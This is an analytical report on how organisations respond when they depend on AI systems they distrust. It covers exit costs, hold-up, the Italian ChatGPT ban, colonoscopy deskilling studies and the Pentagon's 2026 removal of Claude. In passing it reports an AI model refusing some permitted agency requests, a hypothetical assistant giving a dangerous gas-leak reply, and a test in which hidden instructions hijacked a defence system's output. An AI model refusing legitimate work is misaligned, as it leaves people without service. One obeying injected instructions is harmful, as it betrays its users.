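# Exit or trust-building when organisations depend on AI systems they distrust

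## Distrust, dependence and the ways an organisation can respond

Many organisations now use AI systems to answer letters, write code, sort applications and predict faults. Some come to distrust a system after their staff have started to rely on it. Suppose a letting agency uses an AI assistant to answer tenants' emails and book repairs. One evening the assistant emails a tenant that a smell of gas can wait until Monday. The manager no longer trusts it, but the two people who used to run the inbox have left, the repair firms take their bookings through the assistant, and several hundred tenants will still be writing in the next morning.

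*Exit* means ending use of the distrusted system, with or without replacing it. *Trust-building* means spending on evidence or changes that could justify continued use, such as tests, audits, repairs and contract terms. *Containment* means continuing to use the system while limiting what it can reach or do, for instance by letting it draft replies that a person must send. An organisation can combine these responses. It can also carry on as before, often without anyone having decided to.

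*Distrust* here is a judgement that a system, or the body that supplies it, may fail or act against the organisation's interests. *Dependence* is how much the organisation's work would suffer if it lost the system. The *exit cost* is the one-time cost of leaving, including lost output, rebuilding, retraining and new approvals. The *substitute* is the best available alternative, which may be another model, older software or people. A system is *segregable* if the organisation can cut it off or replace it without stopping the work around it. The *supplier* is the company that provides the model or the platform built on it. An *open-weight model* is one whose learned numerical values users can download and run on their own machines, so a dispute with the company that made it need not end their use of it.

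### Competence, behaviour and the supplier

An organisation may distrust a model's competence because the model may be bad at the job. It may also distrust the model's behaviour, since a model that can do a task may also do things nobody asked for. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), an architect of defence surveillance systems says that the same request should give the same result and that a system must not be "talking to some secret server somewhere". Organisations can also distrust the supplier's intentions. The company might raise its prices, change the model without notice or misuse the customer's data, and accuracy tests can't predict any of this.

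How much evidence an organisation needs depends on how it relies on the system. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, give the example of a small code fix written by an AI agent. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, the organisation mainly needs to know whether the fix is correct. If the agent deploys the fix without review, the organisation also needs to know how bad a failure would be and whether the agent behaves consistently, since nobody will catch later mistakes either. Their framework is conceptual and untested on real deployments, but it explains why two departments can reasonably disagree about the same product.

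Relying on a system is also different from trusting it, as philosophers have argued at length. Organisational researchers usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good conduct, and distrust as a confident expectation of bad conduct. Both are attitudes, whereas reliance is behaviour. One practitioner told Bosch and colleagues "I don't trust AI at all", though his firm runs autonomous agents that take apart and modernise old software, with human checks on their work. At a national digital agency in the same study, about 94% of development staff used generative AI every day. They worked under a rule that the lead called "zero trust LLM", under which the large language model (LLM) never receives unmasked personal data.

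Distrust can also be misdirected. *Amongst a Multitude of Algorithms* (Ångström, Mähring and colleagues, 2024) describes a data analytics team inside a multinational technology firm, given the pseudonym GlobalTech. *Dancing with the Dynamic Machine* (Ångström, 2023) gives the full account. The fieldwork took 24 months and included 51 interviews. The team built algorithms for an operations centre that looked after field equipment for about fifty customers. In the summer of 2019, one algorithm overestimated how long a piece of equipment could run without service, and the equipment failed. Operations staff blamed the algorithm, but the analytics team traced the error to an operations employee's mistake, which had entered the algorithm's training data.

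Something similar happened in January 2020, when managers asked the analytics team why a call centre was performing badly. Operations staff controlled access to the customer's system and had not prioritised giving it to the team, so the team worked from inconsistent spreadsheets emailed each day. Managers then rejected its report as deficient. Blame spread from the algorithms to the people who made them, and then to their later work. One data scientist emailed warnings of overheating equipment for almost a year before the operations team accepted the algorithm that generated them.

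Ångström's account of who was really at fault relies on the analytics team's own investigations, and one firm is not enough to show how common the pattern is. Even so, if GlobalTech had replaced the faulty algorithm, the replacement would have learned from the same bad records.

### Why complaints weaken when a customer cannot leave

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for how dissatisfied customers respond. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. Loyalty, an attachment to the firm or group, delays exit and so gives voice time to work. Much trust-building is voice in this sense, as when a customer asks the supplier for test results, a repair or a better contract.

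In later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled having treated exit as generally costless unless loyalty was present, and voice as requiring time, effort and perhaps money. That is about right for a consumer changing brands of toothpaste. But when an AI system is central to an organisation's work, exit can easily be harder than voice, since a complaint might take an afternoon and leaving the system might take a year.

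Customers in that position may well complain more, since they have no other option, but their complaints give the supplier less reason to respond. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach treats both leaving and speaking up as costly. An organisation's leaders can prevent exit by choosing a better policy, and members who speak up win a share of the gain from preventing it. If the members would have stayed anyway, there is no exit to prevent and, on this reasoning, little gain to share. A supplier might still respond to protect its reputation or please a regulator, but it has lost its most direct reason to respond, which is to keep customers from leaving.

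The sociologist Richard Emerson put the same idea in general form in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things B controls and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. B's power over A equals that dependence. A hospital cannot reduce its need to detect illness, so it has to make alternatives easier to get, by testing another product or keeping its staff in practice at doing the work themselves. Either step reduces the supplier's power, even if the hospital never switches. A supplier that earns a large part of its income from one customer also depends on that customer.

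Dependence tends to grow after the contract is signed, and economists call the resulting danger the hold-up problem. *The holdup game* (2020) traces the modern usage to Victor Goldberg, who pointed out in 1976 that a firm can choose among suppliers before it builds a plant, but once the relationship has begun, the chosen supplier is partly sheltered from competition and can "hold up" the customer. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) attributed the risk to investments that are worth more inside a relationship than outside it, and warned that suing over broken promises is often expensive and useless.

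Their best-known example is the car-body maker Fisher Body and its customer General Motors. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, explains that the plants Fisher built to supply General Motors were worth more within that relationship than outside it, and General Motors could threaten to take the difference. In the more famous version of the story, Fisher exploits General Motors. Economists have argued for years about what happened, but the logic applies whichever party made the investment.

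An AI customer makes investments of this kind all the time. It writes instructions that suit one model, connects its records to one platform, trains its staff on one interface and obtains approvals that name one product. Very little of this would be useful with another supplier. A customer who fears hold-up may invest too little to get much use out of the system.

### A simple decision model

A simple calculation shows how the cost of leaving can settle the choice. The baseline is an organisation that already uses the substitute and paid nothing to switch. The distrusted system is worth b more per year than the substitute, but has a yearly chance p of a serious failure, and each failure costs L. Trust-building costs T and lowers the chance of failure to p′. Leaving costs K. The organisation looks N years ahead.

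Suppose N = 5, b = 1, L = 20, p = 0.15, p′ = 0.05 and T = 2, with money in millions.

| Choice | Value over N years | With K = 12 | With K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | N(b − pL) | −10 | −10 |
| Trust-building | N(b − p′L) − T | −2 | −2 |
| Exit | −K | −12 | −1 |

Staying gains 1 a year and loses 0.15 × 20 = 3 a year on average, for a net loss of 10 over five years. After trust-building, the yearly gain and the expected loss cancel out, so the net loss is just the 2 that trust-building costs. With an exit cost of 12, trust-building is clearly the best option and leaving is the worst. If the exit cost is 1 instead, leaving is best, even though the system is exactly as risky as before. Leaving becomes better than trust-building when the exit cost, K, falls below 2.

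If we ignore trust-building, an organisation with no exit cost should drop the system once p passes 0.05, where the expected yearly loss equals the yearly advantage. With an exit cost of K = 12, it should stay until p reaches 0.17. Between 0.05 and 0.17, it is rational for the organisation to keep a system it would not adopt today. With K = 1, that range shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.06.

The same figures illustrate the hold-up problem. After trust-building, the customer is still 10 million better off staying than leaving at K = 12. A supplier that knew this could raise its price by nearly 2 million a year for five years without making leaving worthwhile.

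Containment can be modelled as a change to b, p and L. If limits on the system halve the loss from a failure to 10 and reduce the yearly advantage to 0.6, the total is 5 × (0.6 − 1.5) = −4.5. This is better than carrying on unchanged but, in this example, worse than trust-building.

Of these numbers, p is the least reliable, because serious failures are rare and organisations learn about them slowly from experience. A system with a 15% yearly chance of failure still has a 44% chance of getting through five years without one, so a clean five-year record is poor evidence of safety. In addition, p should include only the risk that removing the system would eliminate. At GlobalTech, some of the risk was in the records and would have remained.

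Trust-building can also reveal a risk without reducing it, as when an audit finds that a system is dangerous. Whether the audit is worth paying for depends on the exit cost. Suppose the 15% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a safe system with p = 0.05 and a dangerous one with p = 0.25. Staying is worth 0 in the safe case and −20 million in the dangerous one. If an audit costing 2 million can establish which system it is, the organisation can stay if it is safe and leave, at −12 million, if it is dangerous. The average outcome is −6 million, or −8 million after paying for the audit, which is better than the −10 million expected from staying without one. If the exit cost were 30 million, the organisation would stay whatever the audit found, so it would spend 2 million on an audit that could not change its decision.

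Trust-building can also raise the exit cost, K, because repairs and test suites made for one product lose their value when the organisation leaves it. If this work raises K from 12 to 18, the value of p at which leaving beats staying rises from 0.17 to 0.23, so the organisation has in effect agreed to tolerate more risk later.

Dependence may also distort the estimate of p. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews evidence that some people put too much confidence in automated advice (automation bias), while others give up on an algorithm after seeing a few mistakes (algorithm aversion). GlobalTech is a suggestive case. When the Covid-19 pandemic sent its staff home in 2020, the operations centre needed data analytics to keep running, and by the end of that year it had 50 algorithms in use. Trust in the algorithms rose, but trust in the analytics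 team did not, and the firm broke the team up in 2021. Some of the new trust was probably earned, since staff were now working with the algorithms regularly and a team of operations experts had joined in building them. But the centre needed the algorithms before it trusted them, so a manager there would find it hard to tell how much of the new trust came from evidence rather than relief.

Another gap in the model is that L measures only the cost to the organisation. It includes harm to tenants, patients or benefit claimants only if somebody makes the organisation pay for that harm or its managers choose to count it.

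### What leaving costs

The obvious part of K is output lost while work slows or stops. K also includes rebuilding connections and moving data, retraining staff or hiring people to do what the system did, and obtaining new approvals where a regulator or security office had cleared the old product. An organisation may also owe charges under its contract, or pay for two systems at once during the changeover. Researchers have measured some of these losses after Italy's ban on ChatGPT and in a study of doctors performing colonoscopies.

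Other damage outlasts the system. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, divides what failed AI systems leave behind into six kinds:

- Legitimacy: the public, or the staff, go on doubting the organisation.
- Accountability: nobody has settled who was responsible, so nobody has learned much either.
- Capability: people have lost the skill or confidence to do the work themselves, or have left.
- Data: the system's scores and labels remain in the records, where later users take them for facts.
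- Procedure: the forms, categories and escalation steps that grew up around the system stay in use.
- Equity: people whom the system wrongly refused or accused still bear the consequences.

Frimpong's two main cases differ greatly in strength as evidence. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed an experimental recruiting tool, which it later dropped, that rated applicants from one to five stars and learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that nobody knows whether three years of its ratings changed how recruiters judged people, and uses the case only to make the idea plausible.

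In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent claims, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt, and youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

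The harm was terrible, but most of it does not belong in K. The families' losses came from the use of the algorithm, and the state owed them redress whether it kept the system or scrapped it. An organisation that counts such debts as a cost of leaving will make staying look better than it is. Lost skills, contaminated records and leftover procedures do belong in K, because someone has to rebuild or clean them before the substitute can work properly. These problems tend to grow the longer the system runs, so an organisation that is going to leave has a reason to leave early.

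### How organisations establish trust

Trust-building covers a wide range of activity. In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners, in fields from banking to undersea robotics, about generative AI in software. The practitioners broadly agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. They disagreed about how to establish that a system meets this description, and Bosch and colleagues sorted their answers into four approaches. The study relies on what people said about their own organisations, so it cannot show which approach leads to fewer failures.

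Operational trust comes from watching results. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines pointed out that airlines had used opaque optimisation programs for decades and judged them by the schedules they produced, with about 10,000 crew members ready to ask why they did not get the shift they wanted. This works when bad results show up quickly. Feedback takes seconds in rescheduling after a disruption and weeks in monthly planning. The method works poorly for failures that go unnoticed or that an organisation can't tolerate even once.

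Engineering trust means trying to find failures before anyone relies on the system, through staged tests, risk analysis and checks that each version must pass. A consultant on undersea vehicles described breaking a customer's wish for one-button operation into some 250 parts and taking each one seriously. The same consultant recalled that engineers once extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and set off its emergency stop. The method also has gaps where the stakes are highest. An architect of driver-assistance systems, whose target is one failure in a hundred million hours, said that the tools to prove an AI system meets such a target do not yet exist.

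An organisation that trusts a system statistically accepts that any single answer may be wrong, as long as errors stay within an agreed range. The defence surveillance architect didn't mind if a system took a hundred tries, provided it reached an acceptable answer fast enough, and wanted continuous monitoring in case its behaviour drifted. The architect said defence customers accept the principle but struggle to define an acceptable range. Recovery is also crude. In an internal test, hostile instructions hidden in the input made the system talk about puppies instead of ships, and the only fix was a full reset that erased everything it had learned.

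Bosch and colleagues call their remaining approach containment-based trust, though the organisation trusts the safeguards around the model and not the model itself. The digital agency's masking of personal data is one example. A telecoms architect offers another, wanting one AI system to write code and a different one to write the checks on it, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only testers of their own work. Unlike better test scores, containment can also limit what a distrusted supplier is able to do, because a company that never receives personal data cannot misuse it. The drawback is expense, since containment can require duplicate models, separate data stores and extra software between the model and everything it connects to, all of which the organisation has to maintain for as long as it keeps the system.

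## The cost of sudden disconnection in Italy's ChatGPT ban and a colonoscopy study

Researchers have measured what happened when two groups of people lost AI help. Programmers in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. Endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, had to work without AI on some days after getting used to it on others. The Italian figures are a poor guide to the effects of a similar ban now, because ChatGPT was four months old at the time and did far less of anyone's work than AI systems do today.

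### How Italy blocked ChatGPT and let it back

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment information (AGI, 2023). Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that provisionally stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people aged 13 and over (*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). Italian users lost access on 1 April.

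This was mostly distrust of the supplier, so the Garante asked OpenAI to change its conduct. In an order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, it gave the company until the end of the month to meet seven requirements and promised to suspend the block once it had done so. The Garante's press release, *ChatGPT*, said the requirements concerned the information OpenAI gave people, the rights of users and non-users over their data, and the legal basis for using that data. OpenAI published more information and, as Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGPT è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia* reported, let users keep their conversations out of training. The service returned on 28 April.

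The Garante could shut OpenAI out of a national market, so it obtained in four weeks what a single customer could hardly have got by complaining. It could also be firm more easily because most of the burden fell on users who had no say in the block.

The investigation continued after the service came back. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis appears in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, found that the court decided the case on a single jurisdictional point without examining whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The annulment therefore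 doesn't settle whether the Garante was right to distrust the company.

### What happened to programmers' output

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment. Their data were public, time-stamped records of users' activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity after the ban with the change over the same days in neighbouring countries where ChatGPT still worked. If only the Italians slowed down, the ban was the likely cause.

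Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban, but that figure refers only to the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile would publish a new software release on a given day. The chance was usually about 2.4%, and the ban cut it by 1.2 percentage points. On the paper's rounded figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 10% to roughly 90%. Total activity and two broader measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an affiliation. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three business days.

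A year later the economists replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different result. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Overall, it found no significant change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, but these users became about a third less likely to close an issue (mark a reported bug or task as resolved).

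Less experienced users did better at first. In the first two business days, they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their suggested edits. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the rise in accepted edits remained statistically significant, but the rise in output was only weakly significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code without their noticing. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction. The study counted users as less experienced if they opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, so the group includes some experienced programmers with new accounts.

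One comparison hints that the ban reduced experienced programmers' output. On projects that Italians shared with programmers from the other countries, experienced Italians' output fell by about a fifth relative to that of colleagues on the same project. But the main analysis shows no such fall, and the 2024 paper as a whole offers little evidence that the ban halved anyone's output.

### Why a quick recovery says little about dependence

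Some users recovered because they kept using ChatGPT through tools that bypassed the block. A virtual private network (VPN) gets round a national block by making a user's connection appear to come from another country. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, the share of Italian Google searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher on Google's scale than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated it would have been without the ban. Over the week, use of the hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by about 9%. Many companies forbid such tools on their networks, so the workaround probably helped people on their own devices more than people at the office.

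Substitutes were also available. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that used OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the ban, and according to Kreitmeir and Raschky so did the chatbots Claude and Bard. In the decision model's terms, the exit cost was low because a programmer could open another tool within minutes. Since almost nobody had to work without AI altogether, the ban shows only that people could manage without one product.

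No one had used ChatGPT long enough to forget how to program, and few firms could have reorganised their staff around it. The measurements in both papers also end well before the ban did. Most programmers in 2023 lost a place to ask questions and get snippets of code, but a block today would interrupt a different kind of work. For example, one firm interviewed by Bosch and colleagues runs autonomous agents to modernise old software, and it would lose the agents doing that job.

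### Endoscopists on the days without AI

Harm can also build up slowly if people get worse at a task while AI is helping them with it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres. Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In late 2021 the centres installed a system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system turned on or off depending on the date, so doctors who had become used to it still had to do many examinations without it.

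Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI system was introduced with 648 from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, the share of patients in whom they detected an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, but these are uncommon and the study was too small to support firm conclusions about them.

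The main objection is that the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, although the centres did randomise whether AI was on or off, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary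 ones even when nothing else changes.

The results from days with AI have two possible explanations. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, more than on days without AI but less than before the system arrived, although the second difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that AI only partly made up for it, or the new patients and heavier schedule may have lowered detection whether or not doctors used AI. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and point out that, if it is right, earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

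Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' practice could lose it in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, argued that doctors with a reliable assistant sensibly shift their attention to other parts of the job. They thought this was unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Three of the study's authors replied to them and other critics, calling their own work hypothesis-generating and asking for better trials. They also noted that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

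Later evidence is more reassuring. Yuichi Mori, one of those three, also worked on a Norwegian trial with 5,013 colonoscopies and 13 endoscopists, who each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row of the table below are comparable.

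| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the system. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have kept waiting for its prompts, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the system, since it had not improved their detection rate.

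A Japanese study makes the first of these explanations less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, even though AI remained in use in the others. But doctors may have improved with practice over those three years, which could have hidden a loss. Together, the three studies suggest that a lasting decline in experienced endoscopists' performance is unlikely over a year or so, and they leave open whether these doctors search less carefully on days when the AI is off.

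### How an organisation loses the people who could take over

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied operators of industrial plants, is the classic account of why unused skills decay. Operators who only watch a machine control the process stop practising. Their manual control becomes clumsier, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Yet they usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it gives operators fewer chances to practise.

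Bainbridge also noticed that operators need time to get a feel for what the plant is doing before they can control it well, so some came in before their shift began. The same need explains much of the disruption when an AI system suddenly stops, because staff have to work out which cases are open, find old procedures and get another tool working. The disruption is unpleasant, but it peaks on the first day and then fades, as it seems to have done among those Italian programmers who slowed down.

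The slower loss of skill comes from staff turnover. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that the next generation will lack those skills. Suppose 20 people in a department can do a job without AI, 15% of them leave each year, and their replacements learn to do it only with AI. About nine of the original 20 remain after five years, and about four after ten. The department loses this ability even if nobody forgets anything, and its results may look excellent throughout.

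None of these studies could have detected that kind of loss. The Italian programmers had learned to code before ChatGPT existed, and the Polish endoscopists had trained decades before AI reached their clinics. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the system in the trial. The department in the example would face a few bad weeks if it switched off its AI in the first year. If it did so in the tenth year, it would also have to train 16 people, and only four people would be left who could teach them.

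## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Italian programmers who lost ChatGPT could open another chatbot within minutes. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, took about seven months in 2026 to stop using Claude, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic. Many of the department's staff thought Claude was the best tool they had. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before he ordered its removal. He objected to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for everything the law allows.

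### Claude on classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Federal judge Rita Lin set out the history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), her ruling in one of two lawsuits Anthropic brought over Claude's removal. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. A Pentagon security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

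Claude was the first AI model that the military approved for classified networks, according to a Reuters report that Military Times carried in March 2026. For a time it was the only model the Pentagon relied on. Claude also became part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the armed forces analyse intelligence and choose targets. Reuters reported that the military used Claude in its operations against Iran and kept using it there after the order to remove it.

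The Pentagon had accepted limits on Claude from the start. By January 2026, Claude's terms of use allowed the Pentagon to use it for purposes including offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. Lin found that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the terms.

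### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's new platform for unclassified work. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

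Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, whereas a customer in a hold-up normally fears that the supplier will make leaving as difficult as it can.

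Two incidents added to the Pentagon's doubts. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might one day interfere. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

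On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other federal agency. Or he might declare Claude essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

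Lin later treated these threats as inconsistent, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was indispensable. But an organisation that depends heavily on a supplier it distrusts may well believe the supplier is both. The threat of compulsion makes much more sense if Hegseth feared that Claude would be unavailable for some missions than if he feared sabotage, because a company forced to hand over its model would have more reason to tamper with it.

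### The orders to remove it

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. He said that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

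Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, so two courts reviewed it. The government had never before applied the label to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days. The ban also had to go into all current and future contracts with defence companies.

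Even then the break was not certain. On 2 March Michael described Anthropic in a memorandum as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

The six-month phase-out was also somewhat inconsistent with the legal case for acting at once. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Hegseth had determined that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, which allowed him to act before hearing from the company. An organisation can reasonably keep a distrusted system for six months if switching it off overnight would do more damage, but the Pentagon accepted the risk of sabotage during that time, while it was at war.

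Agencies that seem to have depended less on Claude dropped it much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. A contractor serving the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. The president had already told staff at the Department of Health and Human Services to stop using Claude when they received instructions to find out what relied on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. Pausing is quick because teams don't have to keep the work going without the system.

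Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The designation under the other law stayed in force, and in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The judges gave more weight to the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. The Pentagon therefore had a legal basis for continuing the removal.

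### Why the Pentagon couldn't simply swap models

Much of the military's use of Claude went well beyond asking a chatbot questions, which is easy to do with a different model. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers in the department had also made agents that sifted large amounts of data, and they expected to lose them. The department and its contractors had made these investments in about two years, and they are the kind that Klein, Crawford and Alchian described in their work on hold-up.

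New systems also needed approval. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Both were predictions from the first weeks of the phase-out. Before the Pentagon puts a new Claude model into service, the department and its cloud providers test its security and compare its answers on realistic tasks with those of earlier models and people. A rival's model would presumably need similar checks, which would take time.

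Users also had to change their habits. An IT contractor said that the department's career technical staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also complained that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. One official said that staff were now using programs such as Excel to do by hand some of the searches through large datasets that Claude used to do. This was less productive, but people could still do the work without Claude. Another senior official accepted that developers were frustrated but thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

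Some staff deliberately delayed the replacement. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle before the six months ran out. Others complied because, as an official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Reuters granted these people anonymity, and their accounts can't show how common the delays were.

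For a single office, waiting was reasonable. Michael himself thought in early March that a deal was close, and an office that left Claude and then returned would have had to switch systems twice. Contractors faced the same uncertainty and had to decide whether to commit to OpenAI, Google or xAI or to leave Anthropic in a way that allowed a quick return. But an office that built more workflows on Claude while it waited also had more to rebuild if the deal fell through.

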